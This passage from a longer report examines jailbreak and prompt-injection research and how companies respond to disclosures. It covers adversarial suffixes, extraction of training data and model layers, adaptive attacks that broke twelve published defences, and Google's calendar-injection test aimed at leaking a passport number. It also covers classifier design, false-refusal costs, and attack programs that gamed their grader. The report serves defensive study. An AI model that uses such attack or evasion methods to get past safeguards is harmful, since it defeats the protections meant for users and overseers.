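| Blocking known strings | Fastest | Reported text and close variants | Few, if the text is unusual |
| Retraining a classifier | Days to weeks | Similar attacks, including some new variants | More false refusals on related subjects |
| Retraining the main model | Usually slowest | Potentially widest, but uncertain | Possible changes to any answer |
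| Removing an interface feature | Quick once the company accepts the loss | Every attack that depends on the feature | Loss of legitimate uses |

A company can use more than one fix. It can block the reported string on the day the report arrives, train a classifier over the following weeks, and use the same examples to train its next model. If it only blocks the string, it can truthfully tell the finder that her prompt no longer works, even though a slightly different prompt may still work.

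### Side effects, release and reply

The classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts to use Amazon's technique also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which Anthropic accepted. It had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak would have to get through this "safety margin" before it reached anything dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that the company made the same choice for biology questions, although it knew this would frustrate legitimate biologists. When a cybersecurity classifier blocks a request, Fable 5's users are told that the weaker Opus 4.8 is answering instead, so a false alarm disrupts their work less than an outright refusal would.

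The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The repair therefore took at most three weeks from the model's launch. The Miami Herald reported that CAISI tested and approved the new safeguards before the government lifted the controls. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, but it gives no figures. The 99% is Anthropic's own figure and applies to the technique that Amazon reported, so it does not measure how well the classifier handles variants.

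Amazon's researchers could expect a reply, since Anthropic worked with their company on the fix. Other researchers who report flaws have less reason to expect one. Google promises to respond promptly and fix vulnerabilities within a sensible time, and in return asks for reasonable notice before publication. The most useful reply would give the date of the fix and the share of attempts that still succeed, because researchers need both to decide what they can safely publish. In three well-known disclosures, researchers had very different amounts of time and help from the companies.

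### Adversarial suffixes, 2023

In July 2023, Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and two colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety showed that software could generate jailbreaks automatically. The software produced strings of characters, called adversarial suffixes, that made chatbots answer requests they normally refused. The researchers developed the suffixes on open models and were surprised that they also worked on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini.

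The researchers told OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the attack in the same week that they published it, according to the Deccan Herald. They printed some of the suffixes used in the attack and held others back. All three companies responded with general statements that described no specific fix. Anthropic said it was researching ways to block such attacks, OpenAI said it was consistently making its models more robust, and Google said it would continue to improve Bard's guardrails.

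The companies could block the published suffixes, but Kolter pointed out that anyone with the method could quickly make as many new ones as they liked. A standard 90-day embargo might have achieved little, because blocking a few strings takes less time than that and nobody knew how to stop the whole class of attack.

The suffixes often look like gibberish, so defenders later found that a filter could measure how improbable text is and reject the strangest. Researchers then developed automated attacks that produce readable prompts, which can get past such filters, according to *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). Three years after the original disclosure, Anthropic still thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

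### ChatGPT's training data, 2023

Milad Nasr, a researcher at Google DeepMind, noticed on 11 July 2023 that an odd but simple instruction made ChatGPT behave strangely. On 31 July his team realised that some of the resulting text came word for word from documents on the internet. ChatGPT was reproducing parts of its training data, including real people's contact details. The team sent OpenAI a draft paper on 30 August, discussed the attack with the company and published the paper 90 days later, on 28 November.

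Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages for about $200. They estimated that a bigger budget would yield at least ten times as much. To prove that the model had memorised the text rather than invented it, they had to collect nine terabytes of public web text and search it for exact matches of at least 50 tokens, the word fragments a model processes. OpenAI could have checked the passages directly against its training data, which outsiders do not have.

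ChatGPT's training as a helpful assistant had hidden the text it memorised without removing it, so earlier tests had suggested that it memorised almost nothing. The attack made ChatGPT release memorised text about 150 times as often as it otherwise did. Retraining a model to refuse a request may therefore be an incomplete repair, because the model may keep the underlying ability and a different prompt may bring it out.

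The team's account, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, distinguishes patching an exploit from fixing a vulnerability. The exploit was the odd instruction, which OpenAI could easily filter out or train the model to refuse. The vulnerability was that ChatGPT had memorised so much text and that a user could make it abandon its normal behaviour. Filtering out one instruction would solve neither problem.

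OpenAI seems to have made at least the easy repair. CPO Magazine wrote that the flaw had reportedly been patched and that journalists who tried the attack got different results or normal answers. But OpenAI had made no public statement, so readers could not tell how extensive the repair was.

Later work on other models suggests that memorisation remains a problem across the industry. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting large portions of copyrighted books from models made by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, although most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text on request, without a jailbreak.

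The researchers notified all four companies on 9 September 2025 and gave them 90 days. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By 29 November Anthropic had removed the Claude 3.7 Sonnet models from its chat product, which ended the exposure there, whatever the reason for the removal. When the embargo ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. This suggests that 90 days was too short for the companies to deal with memorisation, or that some of them did not treat it as urgent. It does not mean that OpenAI's 2023 patch failed, because the researchers used a different method from Nasr's team.

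### Part of a production model, 2024

Some of the same researchers found a flaw that had a much cleaner fix. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that a paying customer could recover the last layer of some commercial models through the API. This layer turns the model's internal calculation into a score for each possible next token. It is a small part of the model, but companies keep such details secret. Nobody had previously extracted precise information of this kind from a deployed model. The attack cost less than $20 on two of OpenAI's older models.

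The attack relied on two features of the interface. One showed customers the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely next tokens. The other, called logit bias, let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely, which helps keep a model's answers to a fixed format. Both features had legitimate uses, but together they revealed much more than either company had intended.

The researchers, one of whom worked at OpenAI, told every service they knew to be vulnerable and warned several others in case a variant of the attack worked there. They got OpenAI's permission before extracting any parameters from its models, checked the results with the company and then deleted the data. OpenAI confirmed that they had correctly measured the internal width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a clue to the model's total size, and asked them not to publish the number. They agreed, but published the widths of older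 models that OpenAI had retired.

Carlini and colleagues suggested several repairs, nearly all with drawbacks. Removing logit bias would stop the attack but break some customers' software. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of its uses. Preventing customers from using logit bias and requesting token scores in the same query would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Adding random noise to the scores would also help, but could make them less useful. Limiting the number of queries would require the company to track every customer's requests, which creates privacy risks.

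OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces before the paper came out in March 2024. The paper describes the changes as preventing the attack or making it more expensive, but does not specify which company did what. Other settings might leak the same information more slowly, according to the paper. Another team had found the same flaw independently, so withholding the finding would not have kept it secret for long.

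Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond the last layer, but researchers have continued to study how much of a model outsiders can copy. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) examines in theory when someone could copy an entire model by querying it, though only for models far simpler than ChatGPT.

This disclosure went better than the other two partly because everyone cooperated and partly because the flaw was easier to repair. The companies could take away something the attacker needed. A jailbreak requires only sending text to the model and reading the answer, and companies can't block that without also blocking the service their customers pay for.

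### How fast a company can fix a jailbreak

Nobody has found a complete solution to adversarial suffixes, which supports Google's claim that jailbreaks need long-term work. *Rapid Response* supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's reply that a few examples can be enough for a quick fix. Its researchers, several of them at Anthropic, studied how quickly a company could block a new jailbreak after seeing it, rather than trying to build a perfect defence.

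Peng and colleagues tested six known jailbreak strategies on three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, each with a separate classifier that checked incoming messages. To build defences, they started with one or a few successful examples of each strategy. Another language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each strategy, aimed at different harmful requests, a step the researchers call "jailbreak proliferation". They used these imitations, together with harmless messages, to build five kinds of defence.

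They tested each defence on new attacks that used the same strategies, and on unseen variants, such as the same trick in a different code or language. They also measured how often each defence refused harmless messages from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

Retraining the classifier worked best. With one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of attacks by a factor of more than 240 for the original strategies and more than 15 for the variants. Suppose a jailbreak had succeeded in 600 of 1,000 attempts before the repair. Afterwards, fewer than three of 1,000 attempts would succeed with the original strategy, but up to 40 would with a variant. Anthropic's 99% figure for the Amazon jailbreak covers only the reported technique, so that fix could also be less effective against variants.

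The experiment also tested a version of string blocking, in which a language model wrote text patterns for a filter. After one example, these patterns cut the success of the original strategies by a factor of more than 15, but they did much worse than the retrained classifier against variants. Without the imitations, attacks of both kinds succeeded against the classifier about 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

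The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless messages than before. That result probably makes the classifier look better than it is, because the researchers also trained it on WildChat messages, and they acknowledge that part of the benefit came from the classifier adapting to that collection. WildChat's ordinary conversations probably also include few of the borderline questions about biology or computer security that a company's classifiers are most likely to block by mistake.

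The study leaves several steps of a real repair untested. Peng and colleagues assumed that the company could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, whereas a real company has to find it among millions of conversations or wait for a report. They did not measure how long a company would take to approve, test and release the new classifier. They also chose the variants themselves, so no attacker could study the repaired system and look for a way round it. They warn that attackers who knew how the method worked might design jailbreaks to exploit it.

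In the Fable 5 repair, Anthropic trained a classifier against a reported jailbreak and released it within three weeks. This pace may not be typical, because the classifier targeted a single technique and Anthropic built it while its most advanced model was offline and the government was waiting.

Google is therefore right about a complete solution but wrong if it means that a company can do nothing useful in the short term. The value of a quick repair depends on the harm. If a criminal needs a jailbroken chatbot's help for weeks to run a fraud, blocking the jailbreak after two days prevents most of the damage. If one answer gives someone the missing step for a biological weapon, the repair comes too late, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge, and the company needs safeguards that stop the first attempt.

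Rapid response also requires at least one example of the jailbreak, and Peng and colleagues recommend disclosure and bounty programmes for getting one early. Google takes jailbreak reports only through its feedback buttons, so it would have to notice the student's conversation and work out her method from it.

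## What a published defence must withstand before it is deployed

The doctoral student's third finding was a classifier that catches many jailbreaks with few false refusals. If she published a result showing that it stops 98% of the attacks in a public collection, OpenAI or Google would still not know how well it works against attackers who have read her paper, or how many ordinary customers it would block. They would also have to work out what it costs to run, whether it makes the chatbot less useful, and how much of the work they would have to repeat for the next model.

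### Attackers who know the defence

Researchers often test a defence against a fixed list of old attacks, or with an attack program not tailored to that defence. Real attackers change their approach when they fail. In an adaptive attack, the tester does the same, using knowledge of the defence to find a way past it.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve defences, choosing for each the method they thought most likely to work. Most of the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Nasr and Carlini had earlier helped to extract training data from ChatGPT. By 2025 they worked at OpenAI and Anthropic respectively, and their co-authors included Google DeepMind staff and several academics.

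Three of the defences add protective text to the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording that a program has optimised to discourage harmful answers. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model on examples of attacks. Four are separate detectors: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.

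The last two defences depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while reading the suspect text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of tampering. MELON runs the assistant a second time without the user's request. If the assistant still takes the same actions, the outside text is probably directing it.

MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate was 2%, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. It succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against both Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Data Sentinel's reported miss rate was close to zero, but the adaptive attack got past it every time and made the model do the attacker's task about as accurately as a model with no defence would.

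The table shows how well the other defences protected Gemini 2.5 Pro against prompt injection. The fixed attack comes with AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an assistant handles email, messages and travel bookings. The last column shows how many of the benchmark's ordinary tasks the assistant completed.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
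|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the assistant it protected completed only about half as many tasks as an unprotected one. MELON looked perfect against the fixed attack but failed against the adaptive one. Keeping its design secret would have helped only a little. In a test on the open model Llama 3.3, attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attack program was given no information about MELON and 95% when it was told how MELON worked.

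Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defences for $20,000 in prizes, without being told which defences they faced. In every challenge, at least one participant succeeded. The participants together succeeded in all 29 scenarios that the attack program also attempted, while the program succeeded in 69%.

This comparison favours the humans, because many people worked on each scenario while the program ran once. The best single participant succeeded in 75% of the scenarios, and the program did better than the other two people who attempted all 29. But the participants found weaknesses that the program missed, so a company that used only automated attacks would have judged some of these systems safer than they were.

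Most of the contestants' attempts failed, so a designer could easily report a low success rate that is accurate but misleading about the risk from repeated attempts. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. If each attempt has an independent 0.4% chance of success, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

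Nasr and colleagues set no strict limit on computing power for their automated attacks, and their program had access to a detector's confidence in each decision, which an ordinary user of Gemini does not. A company might object that this made the attacks too powerful. The researchers reply that they were testing whether a defence can be broken, not how much effort it takes. Effort does matter to a company such as OpenAI, which expects some jailbreaks to exist and aims to make them difficult. But these defences added little difficulty. In the scenarios where the program succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed 13 attempts with no defence and 46 with PIGuard, the most resistant of the seven.

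Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the assistant fixes its plan before it reads any outside text, because their attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. The results therefore do not show that every published defence fails, though the omitted designs suit only a limited set of tasks. The team also considers detectors useful because they stop unsophisticated attackers.

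### Google's test on Gemini

Google had already reached a similar conclusion about its own product. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0 Flash, some from published papers and some that Google developed. In the test scenario, an attacker shares a calendar event containing hidden instructions and tries to make the assistant reveal the user's passport number. Developing a highly successful attack on the undefended model cost less than $10.

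The team used three attack programs. They first built attacks against the undefended model and tried them on the defended one, then built new attacks with the defence in place. The table shows the highest success rate among the three programs.

| Defence | What it does | Attack built without the defence | Attack built against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context examples | Shows the model sample attacks | 67.6% | 98.4% |
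| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Has another model reword the untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | Tells the model, at the end of the prompt, to keep private data private | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Perplexity filter | Rejects improbable text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | Asks the model whether it is under attack | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved-data classifier | Compares the response with the untrusted text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
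| User-instruction classifier | Compares the response with the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Attacks built for the undefended model worked better against two of the defences than adaptive attacks did. Shi and colleagues suspect that a defence can disrupt an attack program without making the model safer. A tester therefore has to run both kinds of attack and judge the defence by the more successful one. By that standard, the retrieved-data classifier failed 68.2% of the time, although its result against adaptive attacks looks respectable.

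Only the warning and the user-instruction classifier did well in both tests, and each would cause problems in a real product. The warning would get in the way of a user who wants the assistant to send her passport number to a travel agent. The user-instruction classifier checks whether an action makes sense given what the user asked for. It does not receive the untrusted text, so instructions hidden there cannot reach it directly. But if a user asks the assistant to forward her work emails and an attacker changes the address, forwarding them still looks like a sensible action. Google also did not measure how often this classifier would block legitimate actions.

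Google trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with safe responses. The success rate of a fixed set of 1,799 attack prompts fell from 92% against Gemini 2.0 to 18% against Gemini 2.5. But the best of the new attacks the team built against Gemini 2.5 succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar scenario. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that without this second test they would have thought the model more robust than it was. Adding the warning to the retrained model reduced that rate to 6.2%, which supports Google's case for using several layers of defence.

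### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic put more effort into testing one family of defences than most academic groups could. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and forbid. For chemical weapons, it allows explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.

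A language model without refusal training then writes requests and answers for each category. Software translates, rewords and disguises these examples, and another process generates jailbreak attempts. The engineers add a pool of harmless messages and train two classifiers on the whole set. One checks the user's message, while the other predicts after every token of the chatbot's answer whether the complete answer will be harmful, and can cut it off partway.

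Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype defence and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. No one reported a jailbreak that got all ten questions answered with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could not have deployed it.

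Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons, with a longer list of permitted subjects and smaller classifiers. It blocked over 95% of a set of automated jailbreaks, whereas the model alone blocked 14%. It raised refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. A version built the same way to cover all four kinds of weapon refused about 1.74% of traffic.

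The human attackers never tested the practical version. Its 95% figure comes from a prepared set of attacks. That set included methods missing from the training data, but Nasr and colleagues found that results from prepared sets can be far too optimistic.

The 2026 successor combined the two kinds of test. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack a system whose computing costs were also low enough for deployment. Its first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the numerical activity Claude already produces while writing an answer, so it adds almost no computation. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier. For those messages, the system combines the scores from the probe and the classifier.

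The attackers spent about 1,736 hours and made 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, which the paper defines as an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions. Nobody got all eight answered with half the detail of an unprotected model, so Anthropic reports that the attackers found no universal jailbreak. But the team defines a universal jailbreak as one that succeeds on a majority of the questions, so the weakness arguably qualifies.

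One weakness in 198,000 attempts is too few to show how much the system improved. In earlier tests, attackers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the previous generation. At that rate, they would find about 3.7 in 198,000, and would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The attackers, questions and prizes also changed between tests. The system may well be better, but this comparison is weak evidence of it. When Cunningham and colleagues tested an earlier two-stage version, experts working outside the bounty programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks.

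An attack that gets through may still produce poor answers. The team disguised questions from a difficult science test using the methods of two successful attacks on the old classifiers. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly when they were undisguised, 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with the other. This helps the defender, but the gap between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find methods that damage the answers less.

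### False refusals at a billion messages a day

When harmful messages are rare, even a very low false-refusal rate can mean that nearly every block is a mistake. Suppose a chatbot receives a billion messages a day and one in 100,000, or 10,000 in total, is harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of them blocks 9,500. If it also blocks 0.1% of the harmless messages, it stops another 999,990, and only about 0.9% of its blocks are correct.

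The result depends heavily on how common harmful messages are. If one message in 1,000 were harmful, about 49% of the messages the same classifier flagged would be harmful. A university team can measure a classifier's error rates on test data, but only the company can estimate how many harmful messages its product receives.

A second, more expensive check on the flagged messages can remove most of the mistaken flags. Suppose it blocks 95% of the flagged messages that are harmful and 1% of those that are harmless. It then blocks 9,025 harmful messages and about 10,000 harmless ones, so nearly half its blocks are correct. Because it runs on only one message in a thousand, it adds only about 10% to the cost of checking, even if it costs 100 times as much per message as the first check.

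However, 975 harmful messages now get through instead of 500. The company can catch the extra 475 by setting the first check to flag more messages, since flagged messages are no longer refused automatically. In the table's last row, the first check flags 99% of harmful messages and 5% of harmless ones. A more accurate second check then blocks 96% of the harmful messages it receives and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

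| Set-up | Harmful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked | Share of blocks that are correct | Messages the second check reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9,500 | 999,990 | 0.9% | None |
| Second check on flagged messages | 9,025 | About 10,000 | 47% | About 1 million |
| More suspicious first check, more accurate second check | 9,504 | About 50,000 | 16% | About 50 million |

The last set-up catches as many harmful messages as the single check and makes a twentieth as many mistakes. But the second check has to read 50 times as many messages as in the middle row, so it must use fairly little compute. These figures also depend on the second check having the same error rates on messages that the first misclassified. Two classifiers trained on similar examples will probably share some mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and their full classifier agreed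 less often than two full classifiers did, which is one reason combining them worked so well.

The final Anthropic system refused 0.05% of messages, which would mean 500,000 refusals a day on a billion messages. If only 10,000 of those messages were harmful, at most 2% of the refusals could be correct. The paper compares the 0.05% rate with the 2025 system's 0.38%. But the previous-generation system that the team built for comparison refused 0.073%, and two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one, so the final system's main advance was its lower running cost.

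An average refusal rate also doesn't show whose questions are refused. If one message in a hundred is about chemistry and all the false refusals fall on those messages, a rate of 0.1% across the whole service means that it blocks one chemistry question in ten. Sharma and colleagues found that the rise in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions. The student would have to test her classifier on the legitimate questions closest to the forbidden subject, because a sample of everyday conversations contains too few of them.

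### Cost, delay and lost ability

The 23.7% overhead of the 2025 classifiers would add $23.7 million to every $100 million a company spent on running the model. The 2026 system uses 3.5% of the computing power of the previous generation of classifiers, so it would add less than $1 million if that generation cost about as much as the 2025 version. Most of the saving came from newer models, more efficient software and sending only suspicious messages to the larger classifier, which together cut the figure to 27.8%. Anthropic then reached 3.5% by using the probe as the first stage, which an outside researcher cannot do with a commercial model.

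How much a defence delays the chatbot's answer depends on when it runs. Shi and colleagues point out that a classifier can run while the chatbot composes its answer, so the user may notice no wait. With paraphrasing, the user waits for both models, because one has to rewrite an email before the chatbot can start reading it. Chatbots show text to the user as they write it, so a classifier that reads answers must be able to judge an unfinished one. If the student's classifier needs the complete answer, a company would have to hold back every answer until the classifier had checked it.

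Some defences make the chatbot worse at harmless tasks. Google found that sample attacks protected an early version of Gemini 1.5 Flash much better when placed at the end of the conversation, but this placement could cut the quality score of its email summaries from 0.29 to as low as 0.12. The Google team thinks a defence is unlikely to reach the product if it significantly harms Gemini's general abilities. Researchers can present such a loss as a trade-off, but a company has less room to accept it because its users can switch to a competitor.

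A defence need not make a model worse at other tasks. After Google trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on attacks, the model still matched other leading models on a public ranking, and Shi and colleagues saw no noticeable loss on other tasks. Google could mix the attack examples into the model's normal training and then run its usual quality checks. An academic who can only retrain a finished model, with far less data, may see a loss that Google could avoid.

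### Upkeep across new models

The same defence can work on one model and fail on the next. In Google's early tests on Gemini 1.5 Flash, no attack succeeded more than 3% of the time against Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, one attack succeeded 75.2% of the time, even though nobody had adapted it to the defence. The first test used email and the second a calendar, so the model may not explain the whole difference. But Google found several such reversals and concluded that it had to retest every defence on each new version of the model.

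A defence can also work better on one model than on another of the same generation. Putting sample attacks in the prompt cut the success rate of one attack program from 97.6% to 89% on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and from 98.2% to 14.6% on the more capable Gemini 1.5 Pro. Pro seems to have learned more from the examples. Greater ability can also increase the danger, because a model that follows instructions well may also follow an attacker's. Google has tested successive versions of Gemini since early 2024 and did not see resistance to prompt injection improve as the models became more capable.

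How much maintenance a defence needs depends on its design. A probe uses the internal activity of one model, so Anthropic would have to train a new probe for each Claude model. A classifier that uses only text is easier to move to a new model, although someone still has to check its thresholds. When a new danger appears, engineers can add it to the constitution and generate new training examples instead of collecting them by hand. If the student wants a company to keep using her classifier, she should publish the process for rebuilding it as well as the trained classifier.

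### Academic tests and real products

University researchers often work with smaller open models because they can download and retrain them. Results on these models can make a defence look better or worse than it would on a larger one. Spotlighting cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama 3.3 completed from 57% to 39%, but it did not lower the share for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Someone who tested only Llama would reject Spotlighting for damaging the assistant, but the reason to reject it for Gemini is that it barely slows an adaptive attacker. Large companies sometimes test on small models too. Google tested one defence, which reads a model's internal activity, on its small open model Gemma because testing it on Gemini would have cost too much.

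Old benchmarks can also give a perfect score to a defence that does nothing. AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, while the adaptive program succeeded 75% of the time. Automated scoring can fail as well. Nasr and colleagues found that attack programs sometimes learned to satisfy the grader without doing what the attacker wanted, so they checked every successful attack by hand.

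Academic tests may also use questions that few real users would ask. Haohan Wang, who studies the safety of language models at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, complains in the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Illinois information sciences researchers develop AI safety testing methods* that much jailbreak research is "trying to test the system in ways that people won't try". The standard test question is how to make a bomb, which he does not think people actually ask. He wants more work on questions about suicide and manipulating a romantic partner, which he considers more likely and more serious.

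Wang is right that a test should use the questions that people who might cause harm would ask. Sharma and colleagues give similar advice about weapons, recommending that testers ask what an attacker would need to know. But how often people ask a question cannot be the only guide to what to test. A company may never receive a serious request for help with a biological weapon and still have good reason to test for one, because a single success could kill many people. Tests for self-harm should therefore use questions that resemble what distressed people write, while tests for weapons should use the most skilled and persistent attackers the company can find.

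Convincing results are hard to get in Wang's field. He and his doctoral student Haibo Jin tested the filters that check a chatbot's answers for hate, violence, sex and self-harm, and proposed two countermeasures that reduced the success rate of their jailbreaks to zero. Most designers of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also reported attack success rates near zero. One of the twelve, RPO, lists a Haohan Wang among its three authors, probably the same researcher. The two countermeasures may be better, but a company would want to see whether attackers who know exactly how they work can defeat them. Wang and Jin have since developed GuardVal, which addresses part of this problem by revising its attacks in response to the model it is testing.

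Academics can reply that the companies withhold the data and model access needed for a realistic test. A student has no access to real ChatGPT conversations or to Claude's internal activity. Anthropic also left some details of its classifiers out of its 2025 paper for security reasons, so other laboratories cannot reproduce the classifiers exactly.

A defence's false refusal rate is hard to measure without a large sample of the developer's real traffic. In 2025, Anthropic tested a classifier on 5,000 conversations and found that it increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 extra refusals, so few that the true increase could have been anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.55 points. Anthropic ran the classifier's successor on real traffic for a month and measured a false refusal rate of 0.05%. At that rate, a sample of 5,000 harmless conversations would contain two or three wrongly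 blocked ones, too few to tell a good classifier from one twice as bad. Public collections of conversations, such as WildChat, cannot show what a particular company's customers ask today.

The reply is much weaker on adaptive attacks. Designers who run their own defence on an open model already know how it works and can attack it as often as they like. Google's attacks on Gemini cost less than $10 each to develop, which most laboratories can afford. Nasr and colleagues advise academics to try to break their own defences by hand and to release the code so that others can try too. By doing this before publishing, the student could find most of the weaknesses that a company would otherwise find for her.

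For the tests that require real traffic, OpenAI or Google could run the student's classifier on their own traffic without letting it block anything, as Anthropic did with its 2026 system, and send her only the totals, not the conversations. They would have to pay for the computing and check her code first, so they would probably do this only for a defence that had already survived a serious attempt to break it.

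## How defences have passed from papers into products

Even if the student's classifier survives a serious attempt to break it, OpenAI and Google can ignore it or build something similar without telling her. Academic work can enter a product when a company rebuilds a published idea with its own engineers, writes a paper with the academics, hires them, funds their research or gives them data. The company can also license a finished defence or buy the start-up its inventors founded.

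Joint papers, grants and job moves are usually public, but they do not show that anything reached a product. When engineers build their own version of a research idea, the product does change, but the only public trace may be a citation in a company paper. The best evidence is a company's statement of which safeguard it deployed and which research it was based on. Google has made such a statement about its Chrome browser. In other cases, outsiders must infer the connection from dates, citations and author lists.

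### Separating instructions from data

When a user asks an assistant to summarise an email, the model receives the request and the email as one run of text, and may obey an instruction in the email. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares this with a flaw in early telephone networks, which carried callers' voices and the network's own commands on the same channel. A caller could get free calls by playing the right tone into the handset. Telephone companies eventually fixed this by giving the commands a separate channel.

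StruQ, a paper by a team entirely at UC Berkeley, describes a language model that receives the developer's instruction and outside text through two channels. The application supplies them separately, and a small program joins them with reserved markers. The program also deletes any copies of the markers from the outside text, so an attacker cannot easily forge the boundary. The team trains the model on ordinary examples mixed with others in which the outside text contains an extra instruction that the correct answer ignores.

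With StruQ, hand-written injections succeeded less than 2% of the time in tests on the open models Llama and Mistral. On Llama, StruQ cut the success rate from 97% to 9% for attacks that another language model had written and refined. Attacks computed from Llama's internal workings still succeeded 58% of the time, down from 97%.

OpenAI published a related method in April 2024, two months after StruQ. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above text from web pages and other tool outputs. The model should still follow lower-ranked instructions that are compatible with those above them. For example, a chatbot set up by a developer to sell cars should speak Spanish if a customer asks, but should not agree to sell him a car for a dollar. A model trained to ignore every lower-ranked instruction would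 also ignore the request to speak Spanish.

OpenAI made different training examples for compatible and conflicting instructions. To teach the model to follow compatible ones, it split a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish into parts, placed them at different levels of priority and trained the model to write the same poem it would have written for the whole request. For conflicting ones, it mostly trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-priority instruction. OpenAI treated every instruction on a web page as conflicting, including harmless ones.

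Wallace and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trained model was up to 63% better at resisting attempts to extract the developer's instructions and more than 30% better at resisting jailbreaks, although its training data contained no jailbreaks. But it was also more likely to refuse harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, and the researchers expected it to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

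How much OpenAI owed to Berkeley is unclear, and the two groups may well have reached similar ideas separately. Wallace and colleagues cite StruQ among several recent proposals for treating outside text as data, and explain how their method differs, but do not credit it as the source of their idea. In a later version of their own paper, Chen and colleagues say that the hierarchy "can be viewed as a generalization of StruQ". But they also note that OpenAI already had a message format, ChatML, that marked where each message came from. OpenAI therefore had part of the design before StruQ appeared, and two months is a short time to read a paper, create the training data and run the experiments.

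Later papers can also get the order of this work wrong. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes OpenAI's hierarchy as the first training-based response to the problem, although StruQ came out earlier. The paper also extends the hierarchy to five levels based on the structure of commercial systems, so academics are now building on the companies' version.

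The evidence that OpenAI deployed the hierarchy is much stronger. When it released GPT-4o mini in July 2024, three months after the paper, it announced that the API version was "the first model to apply our instruction hierarchy method". The programmer Simon Willison quoted the announcement on his blog (Willison, 2024) and suspected that the method would still not be completely effective. The technology site The Decoder reported that the model's results on AgentDojo roughly matched the improvement OpenAI had claimed, but the first jailbreaks were already circulating.

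### From SecAlign to current practice

Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, two of StruQ's authors, continued the work with researchers at Meta. Their next method, *SecAlign* (2024), trains the model on pairs of answers to the same input. One answer does what the user asked and the other obeys the injected instruction. The training makes the first more likely relative to the second by reducing

loss = −log σ(β(Δ₁ − Δ₂)).

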